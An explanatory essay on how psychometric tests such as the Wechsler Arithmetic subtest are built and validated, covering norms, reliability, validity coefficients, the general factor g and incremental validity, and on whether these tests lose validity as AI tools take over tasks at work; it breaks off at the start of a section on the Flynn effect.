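# Should Psychometric Tests Be Redesigned as Work Changes and AI Takes Over Tasks?

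## What do psychometric tests measure, and what makes one valid?

A psychometric test is a set of tasks that an examiner gives everyone under the same conditions to estimate some mental attribute from their answers. Employers use these tests to choose staff, clinicians use them in diagnosis, and schools use them to find pupils who need extra help or harder work. Some of the tasks look like schoolwork. In one familiar kind, the examiner reads out a problem such as "A shop sells three pens for two dollars; what do twelve pens cost?", and the person has to work out the answer, eight dollars, without paper and within a time limit.

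People disagree about whether tasks like this still belong in the tests, now that software, and increasingly artificial intelligence (AI), does so much of the work they resemble. Some want new tests that show how well a person solves problems with an AI assistant, while others hold that what people can do unaided still matters. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), employers want evidence of how well a person does real work with AI, and existing credentials do not supply it.

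### Where the tests came from

Modern mental testing began in France, where a government commission was studying the education of children with intellectual disabilities. In 1905 the psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon produced a scale for identifying these children. According to the textbook chapter *Intellectual Assessment*, they kept an item if older children did better on it than younger ones and if it separated pupils who were succeeding at school from pupils who were failing. They reported the result as a "mental age", so a child with a mental age of seven had done as well as the typical seven-year-old. In 1916 Lewis Terman of Stanford University published an American version, the Stanford–Binet, which kept many of Binet's items with little change.

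The US Army took the method from schools and used it to assign jobs. In 1917 a group under the psychologist Robert Yerkes turned content much like Binet's into paper tests that a clerk could give to a roomful of recruits at once. The aim, according to Popular Science's *Can you pass the U.S. Army's World War I-era intelligence test?*, was to sort recruits quickly into suitable roles and to find men fit to be officers or intelligence specialists. Literate recruits took the written Army Alpha. Sample items in ASVAB's *Army Alpha* include a number series to continue (18, 14, 17, 13, 16, 12) and an analogy to complete (shoe is to foot as hat is to kitten, head, knife or penny). Recruits who could not read, and many recent immigrants, took the Army Beta, which used pictures and symbols.

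David Wechsler gave both Army tests to recruits in Texas, and in 1939 he published an intelligence test for adults. Its descendants, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS) and a companion scale for children, are among the most widely used intelligence tests today. Wechsler invented few of the tasks. In *First publication of subtests in the Stanford-Binet 5…*, Gibbons and Warne (2019) traced each task on the modern scales to its first appearance in print and found that most of the formats date from 1908 or earlier and only three are newer than 1980. Wechsler picked tasks that separated people across a wide range of ability, gave consistent scores and agreed with established tests. According to Gibbons and Warne, he also required the tasks to agree with the opinion of people who knew the examinee, such as a work supervisor.

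### The oral arithmetic subtest

A Wechsler scale consists of short subtests, each with one kind of task. In the fourth edition of the adult scale, published in 2008, the overall IQ score comes from ten core subtests, including Arithmetic. This subtest has 14 story problems, according to Cognitive Atlas' *WAIS Arithmetic* (2013). The person listens to each problem, solves it in their head and answers aloud within a time limit. An earlier version for children had 24 problems. According to CLOSER's *ALSPAC Age 8.5 Arithmetic WISC III*, the first five came with pictures, the examiner read the next thirteen aloud, and the child read out the last six.

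Psychologists call the attribute that a test is meant to measure its construct. Arithmetic's construct is much less clear than its task. The 2008 edition treats the subtest as a measure of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time while using it. The publisher had rewritten the items to depend less on mathematical knowledge and verbal comprehension. Still, solving the pens problem requires a person to understand a spoken sentence, remember three numbers, see which operations to use and carry them out correctly within the time limit. Failure at any of these steps can lead to a wrong answer.

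One way to find out what a subtest draws on is to see which other scores it goes along with, usually by computing correlations. A correlation is 0 when knowing one score doesn't help predict the other, 1 when it predicts the other exactly, and negative when high scores on one go with low scores on the other. In *Measurement of Working Memory on the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale*, Harrison, Beal and colleagues (2024) computed these correlations for 605 students in Ontario who had come to an assessment centre with learning, attention or mental health difficulties. The Arithmetic subtest correlated 0.63 to 0.71 with separate tests of mathematics achievement, but only 0.42 and 0.43 with the two other working-memory subtests, Digit Span (repeating and reordering strings of numbers) and Letter-Number Sequencing (sorting a jumble of letters and digits). Those two correlated 0.61 with each other,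 and 0.27 to 0.56 with the mathematics tests.

So in this group Arithmetic was closer to a mathematics test than to the memory tests beside it. Few of these students were typical of their age group, so the exact figures may not hold for other people, but analyses of broader samples support the same conclusion. In one that Harrison and colleagues cite, Benson, Hulac and Kranzler (2010) estimated how strongly each subtest depends on different underlying abilities. Arithmetic's figures were 0.54 for reasoning through unfamiliar problems and 0.28 for short-term memory, while the short-term memory figures for Digit Span and Letter-Number Sequencing were 0.85 and 0.80.

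### From answers to scores: norms and reliability

Fourteen problems yield a number of correct answers, and that number means little on its own. Test makers give it a meaning with norms, the scores of a large reference group with which they compare each new person. For the 2008 Wechsler scale the publisher tested 2,200 people whose age, sex, ethnicity, education and region closely matched the US census, as Canivez (2010), in *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale—Fourth Edition*, reports. The arithmetic is short. Take the person's score x, subtract the average μ of the reference group, and divide by the group's standard deviation σ, which is a measure of how widely its scores spread:

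z = (x − μ) / σ  and  IQ = 100 + 15z

An IQ of 115 therefore means one standard deviation above the average of the reference group, and doesn't show how many problems an average person can solve. The psychologist Earl Hunt illustrated this with height in *The Role of Intelligence in Modern Society* (1995). A man of six feet six inches is more than two standard deviations above the average for North American men, but about average for professional basketball players. Binet had already written of his scale that "we do not measure, we classify," in a passage that McGraw Hill's *Alfred Binet* reproduces. According to research that Harrison and colleagues cite, young Canadians get lower scores on the Wechsler scale when the same answers are compared with Canadian norms rather than American ones.

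Reliability is the consistency of scores. Classical test theory, the oldest mathematical account of it, treats each observed score X as a true score T plus an error E, and defines reliability as the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in true scores:

X = T + E  and  ρ = σ²(T) / σ²(X)

Canivez gives reliabilities of 0.97 to 0.98 for the overall IQ on the 2008 scale and 0.71 to 0.96 for single subtests. The typical error in a score is the standard deviation times √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the reliability. For an overall IQ with a reliability of 0.97, the typical error is about 2.6 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 15. For a subtest with a reliability of 0.71, it is more than half a standard deviation, which is why psychologists rely much less on a single subtest than on a sum of ten.

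Longer tests are more reliable, because errors on different items partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the gain from making a test k times as long with items of the same kind:

ρ(k) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Doubling the length of a subtest with a reliability of 0.71 raises its reliability to 0.83. Canivez cautions that most published reliabilities are best cases because they leave out examiners' mistakes and changes in the person over time. When 298 people retook the 2008 scale after an average of 22 days, their scores rose, with the largest gains on the puzzle-like subtests.

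A highly reliable test score can still be useless. A tape measure gives consistent results, but knowing applicants' heights would not help an employer choose accountants.

### What a validity coefficient amounts to

The obvious way to check a selection test is to compare its scores with a criterion, the outcome the test is supposed to predict, such as job performance or wages. The correlation between the scores and the criterion is called the validity coefficient. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* describes how psychologists in the first half of the twentieth century judged a test's validity almost entirely by how well its scores predicted the criterion.

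Correlations between test scores and job performance tend to look small. For the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Department of Labor used until the late 1980s to screen applicants for blue-collar and lower white-collar jobs, almost all the observed correlations with performance were between 0.2 and 0.3. John Hunter, who reviewed the same studies, estimated the true correlation at about 0.5 after statistical adjustments. Hunt thought the truth was probably somewhere in between, at least for jobs of a similar kind.

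Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that goes along with variation in test scores. The correlation can also be converted into a figure closer to what an employer sees, the share of above-average scorers who turn out to be above-average performers. If scores and performance both follow the normal bell curve, that share is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians.

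| Correlation | Correlation squared | Above-average performers among above-average scorers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |

When test scores correlate with job performance at 0.3, they account for only 9% of the differences in performance. But an employer who hires 1,000 above-average scorers can expect about 600 above-average performers, compared with 500 if it hired at random. This comparison is the better guide to a test's value in hiring, because the average gain in performance from choosing high scorers is proportional to the correlation, not to its square, which gives the 9%. Prediction for a single applicant is still weak. At a correlation of 0.3, four in ten people with above-average scores will perform below average, and even at 0.5, one in three will.

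All of this assumes that an extra point on the test matters as much at one part of the scale as at any other. Hunt doubted this, and thought that a certain amount of measured ability matters a great deal for getting into a demanding field, but that further ability adds less and less.

### Why validity belongs to a use

A single correlation turned out to be too narrow a basis for judging validity, because some attributes, such as working memory, have no one outcome against which to check a test. From the 1950s, psychologists therefore also asked whether a whole pattern of evidence fitted the claim that a test measured a given construct. Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), combined these approaches into one concept that covers both what scores mean and the consequences of acting on them. The standard definition of validity is now the degree to which evidence supports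 interpreting a score in a certain way for a certain purpose, so the same test can be more valid for one use than for another. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, held that new findings can strengthen or overturn the case for a test over time.

Peh and colleagues follow the measurement theorist Michael Kane in describing validation as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. Suppose a company gives applicants an oral arithmetic test. It infers a score from an applicant's answers and uses the score to infer how the applicant would do on other problems of the same type. It then infers how the applicant would do in the job and uses that prediction to decide whom to hire. A highly reliable test can support the first two inferences without supporting the third.

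Messick identified two main ways a score can mislead, one of which is that the test leaves out part of what it should measure ("construct under-representation"). Digit Span and Letter-Number Sequencing, for example, both present their items aloud, so together they miss the part of working memory that stores what people see. The US Army found a larger gap when it compared its aptitude tests with enlisted soldiers' later performance. In that study, which Hunt summarises, the tests were good predictors of job knowledge and the ability to operate machinery, but had almost no relation to initiative, leadership or cooperation with colleagues. The scores were therefore an incomplete measure of how good a soldier would be overall.

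The other threat is that a test measures something it should not ("construct-irrelevant variance"). In *Math anxiety differentially affects WAIS-IV arithmetic performance in undergraduates*, Buelow and Frakey (2013) gave students the three working-memory subtests and anxiety questionnaires. Anxiety about mathematics predicted lower scores on Arithmetic, even among students with the same mathematical skill, but not on the other two subtests. The early Army tests similarly put rural and non-white recruits at a disadvantage because these men had less experience of standardised testing. Irrelevant influences, such as cheating, can also raise scores.

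Whether an influence counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Calculation skill contaminates a measure of working memory, but it is part of what a test of numerical reasoning should measure. Harrison and colleagues found that students with a learning disability averaged 84.5 on the working-memory index when it included Arithmetic and 88.5 when Letter-Number Sequencing replaced it. Clinicians treat the first score as impaired and the second as average, so a student who is only bad at arithmetic could be wrongly diagnosed with poor memory. Harrison and colleagues would therefore drop Arithmetic from the working-memory score but keep it in the overall IQ, because it correlates strongly with general mental ability, or *g*, which is what scores on different mental tests have in common.

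Clinics and employers differ even more in the evidence they need. A neuropsychologist who suspects dementia or a brain injury needs to know whether the patient's scores are low for someone of that age and background, or have fallen since an earlier test. The evidence that matters is how well the scores separate people with the condition from people without it. Canivez warns that a difference between group averages is not enough, because the groups may overlap too much for anyone to classify an individual. An employer needs evidence that scores are related to performance in the job on offer. The evidence that Canivez found in the manual of the 2008 Wechsler scale covered the content of the tasks, the relations among subtests, correlations with other tests (0.65 to 0.88 with broad measures of school achievement) and differences between clinical groups and matched controls, but included no studies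 of people at work.

A test can thus be valid for diagnosis but not for hiring, or the reverse. An exam in tax law, for example, may pick good tax advisers and be useless for detecting a head injury. The American *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which Canivez quotes, therefore call for a separate rationale for each use that a publisher recommends. Validity can differ even between similar uses. According to Hunt, military and civilian studies found that intelligence tests predict performance in training better than performance on the job, so the same score is stronger support for deciding whom to train than for deciding which experienced worker to hire.

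## Why might a test lose validity when work changes?

A test can lose validity without anyone changing it, because its validity coefficient depends on what the job demands as well as on the test. Suppose that in 1960 a firm chose its bookkeepers with an oral arithmetic test. Bookkeepers added columns of figures all day, and those who calculated quickly and accurately probably kept better books. Accounting software now does the adding. The firm could give the same test today and get equally reliable scores, but speed at mental addition would make little difference to the accounts. Noticing that a colleague had entered the same invoice twice would matter more.

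People who want new tests think that something like this has happened across much of the economy, and that AI is speeding it up.

### A century of similar tests

Schoolwork shaped the theory of mental ability as well as the tests. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability underlies performance on all kinds of mental task. Hunt points out that Spearman based this on the results of English schoolchildren, and the psychologist Patrick Kyllonen describes the tests Spearman analysed as mostly samples of school-like tasks.

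Some psychologists who study people at work have sharply criticized today's tests. Scherbaum, Goldstein and colleagues (2012), in *Intelligence 2.0*, wrote that their field had used intelligence scores mainly to predict performance and examine racial differences, and had done "relatively little in recent times" to study what intelligence is or how to measure it. They said clinical psychologists, neuropsychologists and education researchers had made more progress. Kato, Cheban-Gore and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Ability Testing in the Workplace*, repeated the complaint, writing that ability measurement in the workplace had "changed very little over the past century". Scherbaum and Goldstein worked on both papers, so the second is not independent support for the first. But the task formats on the Wechsler scales are old, which fits their criticism.

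Much of the evidence that the tests work is also old. According to *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, the best-known data on how cognitive ability relates to job performance date from more than 50 years ago, before office workers had personal computers.

Scherbaum and colleagues object that employers measure intelligence with outdated instruments, though age alone does not make a test bad. They call intelligence "arguably more important than ever" for success in business, because business has become more complex and changes constantly.

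Kato and colleagues introduce seven studies that point to what better tests might do. Goldstein and colleagues (2023) used a modern ability test to predict performance in public safety jobs, with much smaller gaps between Black and white applicants than traditional tests usually produce. Kato and Scherbaum (2023) returned to the General Aptitude Test Battery to study "ability tilt", a person's strength in one ability relative to another. Tilt predicted job performance even after accounting for general ability, and the direction of the effect depended on the job. Being stronger with words than with numbers could help in verbal work and hurt in quantitative work. If that is right, a job that changes from calculating to writing will suit different people, even among those with the same overall score.

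The studies also show a drawback of modernising tests. A meta-analysis of game-like assessments by Bipp and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.45 with traditional ability tests after statistical correction, which is too low for employers to use them interchangeably. Game-like tests may also measure persistence and experience with games. None of the seven studies examines people working with an AI assistant, so they support updating tests in general more than the particular changes AI might require.

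### When employers need different skills

A test can lose validity when employers start to need skills it does not measure. Hunt forecast such a change in *Will We Be Smart Enough?* (1995). Automation and telecommunications had already removed many jobs based on routine tasks or physical strength. Hunt expected that companies would then reorganise continually, and that employees would need to combine several responsibilities, adapt quickly and solve problems creatively.

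Hunt also wrote about this in response to *The Bell Curve* (1994), in which Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray argued that a technological society increasingly rewards intelligence. Hunt agreed that demanding occupations, such as system designer and portfolio manager, were gaining value compared with less demanding ones, such as bookkeeper and bank teller. But he thought the economic issue was "what skills people possess, not what their IQ scores are".

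A study by his colleague B. B. Levidow shows the difference. Levidow gave high-school students a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, before and after a year-long physics course. Their scores did not change, although they had learned a great deal of physics by national standards. An employer who saw only the intelligence scores would have concluded that the students had learned nothing. However, scores on the first test did predict which students would learn the most.

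Hunt's account only partly supports the case for new tests. He argues that people facing a new kind of problem have to build a mental picture of it from scratch, which puts a heavy load on working memory. With experience, they recognise familiar patterns and apply solutions that worked before, so the load falls. General ability should therefore matter most while people are learning a job. This fits military data, in which recruits' scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test were strongly related to their performance in the first few months, and still related, but less strongly, after two years.

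On this view, frequent changes in work could make conventional tests more useful, because each new system turns experienced workers back into beginners, whose performance the tests predict best. Hunt expected technology to raise the demands on people's thinking outside work as well. Credit cards, for example, let ordinary households borrow and invest in ways once open only to the wealthy, but managing the debt took some sophistication. He mainly recommended better education and training, and did not propose replacing ability tests with tests of the new skills.

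### When a tool does the tested task

A test can also lose validity when employers still want the same results. The firm in the bookkeeping example wanted accurate accounts in 1960 and still does. But software now does the arithmetic that the test resembles, so differences in applicants' mental arithmetic no longer affect the accuracy of the accounts.

In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo distinguishes between handing a task to a machine and using a machine to extend one's own thinking. Someone who finds an address with a phone's map is doing the second, because the phone shows the position and the best routes, but the person still moves through the city and decides where to go. Hernández-Orallo argues that if people can do more with such tools, "they should be evaluated with those tools". Many mathematics exams already allow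 calculators, and almost nobody writes without a spell checker, so a test that forbids these tools measures a situation that people rarely face.

Hernández-Orallo adds that tools change abilities as well as tasks. People remember fewer facts because they can look them up, which psychologists call the "Google effect". A memory test taken without a phone would show a decline, even though the same people can answer more questions with a phone than their grandparents could. He considers them more capable overall, provided that the technology does not fail. That condition matters much more in some jobs than in others.

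*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument, starting from tests of AI systems. Many of these tests forbid tools, although current systems routinely use search engines and run their own code. The paper compares this to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write, and concludes that if people are the comparison, "human reasoning should also be evaluated with its characteristic tools". It also argues that intelligence belongs to the person and the tool together, so a pure general ability is no longer well defined.

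That last step goes too far for hiring. An employer who gives every employee the same software still has to choose between people, and needs to know how much difference each would make. The joint score of a person and a tool is useful for this only if differences between people change the score.

AI also differs from the tools that Hernández-Orallo describes, such as spell checkers and maps, which leave most of the work to the person. Peh and colleagues write that a calculator "computes but does not decide what to compute", whereas an AI assistant can often produce the complete answer. This difference strengthens the argument that unaided skill has lost value, but it also makes the proposed replacement harder to build, because a candidate's score might mostly reflect the AI.

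The writer Freddie deBoer applies the argument to general mental ability, or *g*. He reasons that if *g* is a capacity for raw intellectual processing, it should lose economic value once software does the processing. Computers overtook people long ago at chess, a game that rewards this kind of ability. He also predicted that code would one day write code, which it now does. He thinks the people with the most to lose are the many whose jobs depend on *g* but who are not exceptional at them. He expects social, emotional and therapeutic skills, which IQ tests do not measure well, to hold their value. DeBoer calls his post speculation, and it contains no data.

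Some experimental evidence supports this mechanism. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people who worked on multiple-choice questions first alone and then with a chatbot. The same advantage in solo ability helped less than half as much with the chatbot as without it (it raised the log odds of a correct answer by 0.46 rather than 1.00). The questions were short and had known answers, while jobs include many other kinds of work.

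AI can set off both mechanisms at once. The economist Glenn Loury (2026) gives the example of a junior analyst who uses AI to write a financial report. The AI produces a polished document with charts and projections in seconds, so skill at drafting reports counts for less. The analyst's task is now to judge whether the assumptions make sense, the data are reliable and the conclusions follow. Mistakes in that judgement can be expensive. Peh and colleagues cite research in which people who relied on an AI assistant for work beyond its abilities did worse than they would have done without it.

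How a test maker should respond depends on why the test is losing validity. If employers need an additional skill, the obvious response is to add a measure of it and keep the old test for the parts of the job that still use the old skill. If a tool now does the tested task, the old measure may no longer be useful, and adding to it will not help.

### How much validity is lost

A simple model shows how large the loss might be. Suppose that performance in a job depends on an old skill, which the test measures, and a new skill, which it does not:

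performance = a × old skill + b × new skill + noise

All three quantities are standardised, so each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weight a is how many standard deviations performance rises when the old skill rises by one standard deviation and the new skill stays the same, and b is the equivalent for the new skill. The noise is everything else that affects performance, such as motivation and luck, and is unrelated to either skill.

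For standardised quantities, the correlation is just the average of their product. To find the test's validity, multiply both sides of the equation by the old skill and take averages. The old skill times itself averages 1, the old skill times the new skill averages ρ, the correlation between the two, and the old skill times the noise averages 0. This leaves:

validity = a + b × ρ

The first term is what the old skill contributes directly to the job. The second term is there because people who are good at the old skill tend to be good at the new one too, so the test identifies some of the right people even for work it does not resemble.

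Now suppose a job changes so much that the two weights swap, from a = 0.5 and b = 0.1 to a = 0.1 and b = 0.5. If ρ is 0.34, validity falls from 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.34 = 0.53 to 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.27. If ρ is 0.8, it falls only from 0.58 to 0.50. The last two columns of the table give the share of above-average scorers who perform above average.

| Correlation between the skills (ρ) | Validity before | Validity after | Above-average performers before | Above-average performers after |
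|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 68% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 70% | 67% |

If the skills are weakly related, an employer who hires 1,000 above-average scorers would get about 680 above-average performers before the change and 590 after it, so the test would lose half of its advantage over hiring at random. If the skills are strongly related, the employer would get about 700 before and 670 after, and might never notice the drop.

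In this example, when an amount d of weight moves from the old skill to the new one, validity falls by d × (1 − ρ). Here d is 0.4, so the loss is 0.4 × 0.66 = 0.26 in the first case and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 in the second. Validity falls only if the weights have moved and the two skills don't always go together. If they do (ρ = 1), the same people come out on top however far the weights have moved.

The dispute about redesign therefore depends on how far the weights have moved and how strongly the old and new skills correlate. Hernández-Orallo and deBoer mainly make claims about the weights. Even if they are right that unaided calculation or memory matters much less at work, the old tests could still choose nearly the same people. Defenders of the tests can point out that scores on very different mental tasks correlate, which is a reason to expect ρ to be high. But they need it to be high for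 the particular skills that work now demands.

The lower value of ρ in the example is Riedl and Weidmann's main estimate of the correlation between solo ability and ability to work with AI. Their estimate was 0.64 among people who had answered more questions alone, whose solo ability can be measured more precisely. With ρ at 0.64, the same change in the job would cut validity from 0.56 to 0.42, about half the loss at the lower value.

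In the same model, a test of the new skill would have a validity of b + a × ρ after the change. When ρ is 0.34, that is 0.53, twice the validity of the old test, and the employer would recover everything it had lost. When ρ is 0.8, the new test would reach 0.58 against the old test's 0.50, and an employer would have to weigh that smaller gain against the cost of building the new test and showing that it works.

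Real tests measure skills with some error, which lowers all of these figures. A subtest with a reliability of 0.71 would have 84% of the validity in the table, because validity is proportional to the square root of reliability. The old test would still lose the same proportion of its validity when work changes, but a new test with low reliability could lose much of its advantage.

A bigger limitation is that the weights need not trade places. Suppose that software takes over the old task and no new skill becomes important, so that a falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and b stays at 0.1. With ρ at 0.34, the old test's validity falls to 0.13, and a test of the new skill would have the same validity. Performance now depends mostly on things that neither test measures. So showing that AI has made an old test useless doesn't show that a test of working with AI would do better. The new test can do better only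 if people's skill with AI makes a substantial difference to how well they do the job.

The weight on the old skill could also rise. Loury argues that if AI is a substitute for human intelligence, it will act like eyeglasses, which made poor eyesight irrelevant to most people's job prospects. Unaided reasoning would then matter less and skill with the tools would matter more, as in the worked example. If AI is a complement, it will make capable people more productive and widen their lead. A top lawyer, for instance, could survey far more case law while still relying on their own judgement of what matters. Loury expects AI to be more of a complement to high-level thinking in the near to medium term. If he is right, and conventional tests capture the abilities that AI amplifies, their scores could predict performance in such jobs better over the next few years than they do now.

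## Does the content of a test matter if all mental tests share a common factor?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tasks seem unrelated. Psychologists call this the positive manifold, and Kyllonen describes it as universal. In PISA, the OECD's international survey of fifteen-year-olds, scores in mathematics, reading, science and problem solving correlate at 0.8 to 0.9.

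The main defence of the existing tests starts from this common factor. If it reflects one general ability, an employer can estimate that ability from almost any varied set of mental tasks, and an arithmetic problem read aloud can help predict performance in a job that involves no arithmetic.

### How to extract a common factor

Factor analysis uses the correlations among a set of tests to estimate what they have in common. Nye, Ma and Wee (2022), in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, pooled such correlations from 159 datasets. The table gives their figures for four kinds of test: number tests (including arithmetic), reasoning through unfamiliar problems, picturing and transforming shapes, and speed at easy tasks. They adjusted the figures for range restriction, which lowers correlations when the people in a study vary less than people in general.

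| | Number | Reasoning | Shapes | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | – | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Reasoning | 0.51 | – | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Shapes | 0.48 | 0.38 | – | 0.28 |
| Speed | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.28 | – |

In the simplest model, each score depends partly on a common factor, *g*, and partly on something specific to that test:

score = λ × g + specific part

The number λ is the test's loading, which is also its correlation with *g*. All scores are standardised, and the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to each other. Two tests then correlate only because both depend on *g*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings:

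r₁₂ = λ₁ × λ₂

Three tests are enough to solve for the loadings. Multiplying the number–reasoning correlation by the number–shapes correlation and dividing by the reasoning–shapes correlation cancels the other two loadings and leaves the square of the number loading: 0.51 × 0.48 / 0.38 = 0.64. The number loading is therefore 0.80. Dividing 0.51 and 0.48 by 0.80 gives loadings of 0.64 for reasoning and 0.60 for shapes.

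This model can nearly always fit three tests perfectly, so the fourth, speed, is needed to check it. Speed correlates 0.49 with number, which implies a loading of 0.61 for speed. The model then predicts that speed correlates 0.39 with reasoning and 0.37 with shapes. The correlations in the table are 0.38 and 0.28, so one factor reproduces most of the table but overestimates the correlation between speed and shapes.

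For larger tables, software finds the loadings that best fit all the correlations at once. When Nye and colleagues did this with six abilities, number tests had the highest loading, 0.86, and tests of general knowledge the lowest, 0.46. Squaring these loadings shows that *g* accounts for 74% of the differences in number scores and 21% of the differences in general knowledge. Kyllonen gives 30–70% as the usual range. A single factor fitted the six abilities acceptably only after the researchers let general knowledge share something beyond *g* with number tests and with reading and writing.

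Arithmetic is therefore one of the better single indicators of what mental tests have in common, even though it looks like schoolwork. But a test's loading depends on which other tests are analyzed with it. Among the Ontario students described earlier, the same calculation gives the Wechsler Arithmetic subtest a loading of only 0.54 on what it shares with the two other working-memory subtests.

A common factor also doesn't prove that a single mental capacity exists. Kyllonen describes a rival account, proposed by Godfrey Thomson in 1916, in which each test draws on a sample of many small mental elements and two tests correlate because their samples overlap. Recent network models develop the same idea. Thomson's account and the single-capacity account can produce the same table of correlations, but they differ on what to expect from a new kind of task. On Thomson's account, existing tests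 predict performance on the new task only to the extent that they draw on the same elements.

### The indifference of the indicator

Spearman concluded in 1927 that if every mental task depends partly on *g*, the choice of tasks hardly matters, provided there are enough of them and they vary. He called this the "indifference of the indicator".

The reason is that the specific parts largely cancel out in a total. Suppose that k subtests all have the same loading λ. The correlation between their total and *g* is:

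kλ / √(k + k(k − 1)λ²)

If each of ten subtests correlates 0.6 with *g*, their total correlates 0.92 with it, and the total of any nine correlates 0.91. An employer who dropped arithmetic from such a battery would lose almost nothing, and one who kept it would do little harm. So when a test is long and varied, much of the argument about whether a particular subtest is out of date matters little. It matters more for an employer who relies on a short test with one kind of task, like the bookkeeping firm in the earlier example.

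The model also shows how much *g* protects a test's validity when work changes. The correlation between the ten-part total and any other skill is 0.92 times that skill's loading on *g*. For a new skill with a loading of 0.86, like the number tests, the correlation is 0.79. For one with a loading of 0.46, like general knowledge, it is 0.42. In the earlier example, where the job's weights on the old and new skills swap, the test would lose about 15% of its validity with the first skill and more than 40% with the second. We can't tell from the correlations among the old tests which of these a new skill will resemble.

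### Evidence from jobs

*General mental ability in the world of work* (2004), the classic statement of the defence, presents evidence that general ability predicts both the level of occupation people reach and their performance within it better than any other ability or trait, and better than job experience. Newer estimates of the correlation with performance are lower but still positive.

If content is irrelevant, a test that resembles the job should predict no better than one that does not. Nye and colleagues tested this by comparing the ability measured in each study with the job's requirements, taken from the study itself or from O*NET, a database of American occupations. A number test, for example, counted as a match if numerical skill was among the job's top three requirements. Matching made almost no difference to validity (a regression weight of 0.02, not statistically significant).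 They also cite Murphy and colleagues (2009), who combined subtests of the US military's aptitude battery, the ASVAB, and found very similar validities for combinations with different content.

This fits badly with the earlier finding that the effect of "ability tilt" depends on the job. Nye and colleagues suggest that their performance measures were too broad to show an effect of matching. An arithmetic test might predict how well an accountant handles figures but add little to a prediction of the accountant's overall rating.

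*The Validity of General Cognitive Ability Predicting Job-Specific Performance Is Stable* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2024) is the largest test of how long validity lasts. The researchers reanalysed historical data on 10,088 people in 31 military occupations. They examined whether the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which combines mathematics and verbal scores, predicted performance in each person's own job better among newcomers than among people with longer service. Across the occupations, the difference was close to zero.

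Hunt and the military data he cited had suggested that tests predict performance less well as workers gain experience, and *Is the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Job Performance Stable Over Time?* describes a similar model. Hambrick and colleagues' result supports the defence of conventional tests, since a school-like test still predicted performance in very different jobs after the work had become familiar. But it also weakens the earlier argument that frequent changes in work make these tests more useful, because that argument assumed they predict performance better among beginners.

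The data also cannot show what happens to validity when a machine takes over the part of the job that the test resembles, because the experienced mechanics had done much the same job as the others, only for longer.

### What general ability leaves out

Incremental validity is how much adding one measure to another improves prediction. For decades the standard view was that specific abilities had almost no incremental validity over general ability, or g. Psychologists summed this up as "not much more than g".

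Nye and colleagues argue that earlier researchers studied the wrong tests, because a test that correlates 0.85 with *g* can add little beyond it. The best-known studies used the ASVAB. When Drasgow (2013) fitted a single factor to that battery, all but two of its subtests had loadings above 0.79, and the military has since dropped those two. Test makers who wanted an efficient measure of *g* had removed the content most likely to add information beyond it.

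They therefore collected 896 correlations between ability and performance from 201 samples in studies since 1990, covering a wider range of abilities. In one analysis, they estimated *g* from the six abilities and then calculated how much each ability added once *g* was in the model (last two columns below).

| Ability | Loading on *g* | Added effect on training performance | Added effect on job tasks |
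|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.86 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Reading and writing | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Reasoning | 0.63 | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Shapes | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Speed | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| General knowledge | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The abilities least tied to *g* added the most to the prediction of performance. Number tests added nothing, so they predict performance almost entirely through what they share with other tests. Spearman's claim therefore holds up well for arithmetic, and the value of arithmetic tests in selection does not seem to come from any use of arithmetic at work. The claim fails for speed and general knowledge, because an employer who leaves them out loses information that the other tests cannot replace.

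It is harder to say how much of the prediction comes from *g*. Relative-importance analysis takes the variation in performance that a set of tests explains and divides it among the tests. Using this method, Nye and colleagues attributed 9% to 12% of the explained variation to general ability, depending on the kind of performance. Lang and colleagues (2010) had earlier attributed 10.9% to 28.6% to it, using a German test. These small shares, which seem to undermine the case for *g*, depend on how the method treats the overlap between *g* and the narrow abilities. It splits the overlap among all of them, whereas the theory treats the overlap as *g* itself.

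A different calculation attributes most of the predictive power to *g*. When *g* was the only predictor of training performance, its path in the model was 0.57, which means it explained about 32% of the differences between people. The model with all six abilities explained 37%, so the narrow abilities added about five percentage points.

In another analysis, Nye and colleagues used separate tests of general ability, and the narrow abilities raised the explained share from 12% to 45%. That gain is less trustworthy because general ability had a weight of −1.08, as if brighter trainees did worse. They attribute this at least partly to predictors that correlate too closely for the regression to separate them. The evidence on speed is also fairly thin, with only 15 studies.

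General knowledge and speed at easy tasks, the abilities that add most to prediction beyond *g*, may become less important at work because search engines and software readily supply them. Tests could then lose that extra predictive power, even if *g* predicts as well as before.

### Scores that rose at different speeds

The theory does not predict whether skills change together from one generation to the next, and they have not. The Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ over time, was about three points a decade in the United States for much of the twentieth century. It is named after James Flynn, a political scientist who documented it in the 1980s.

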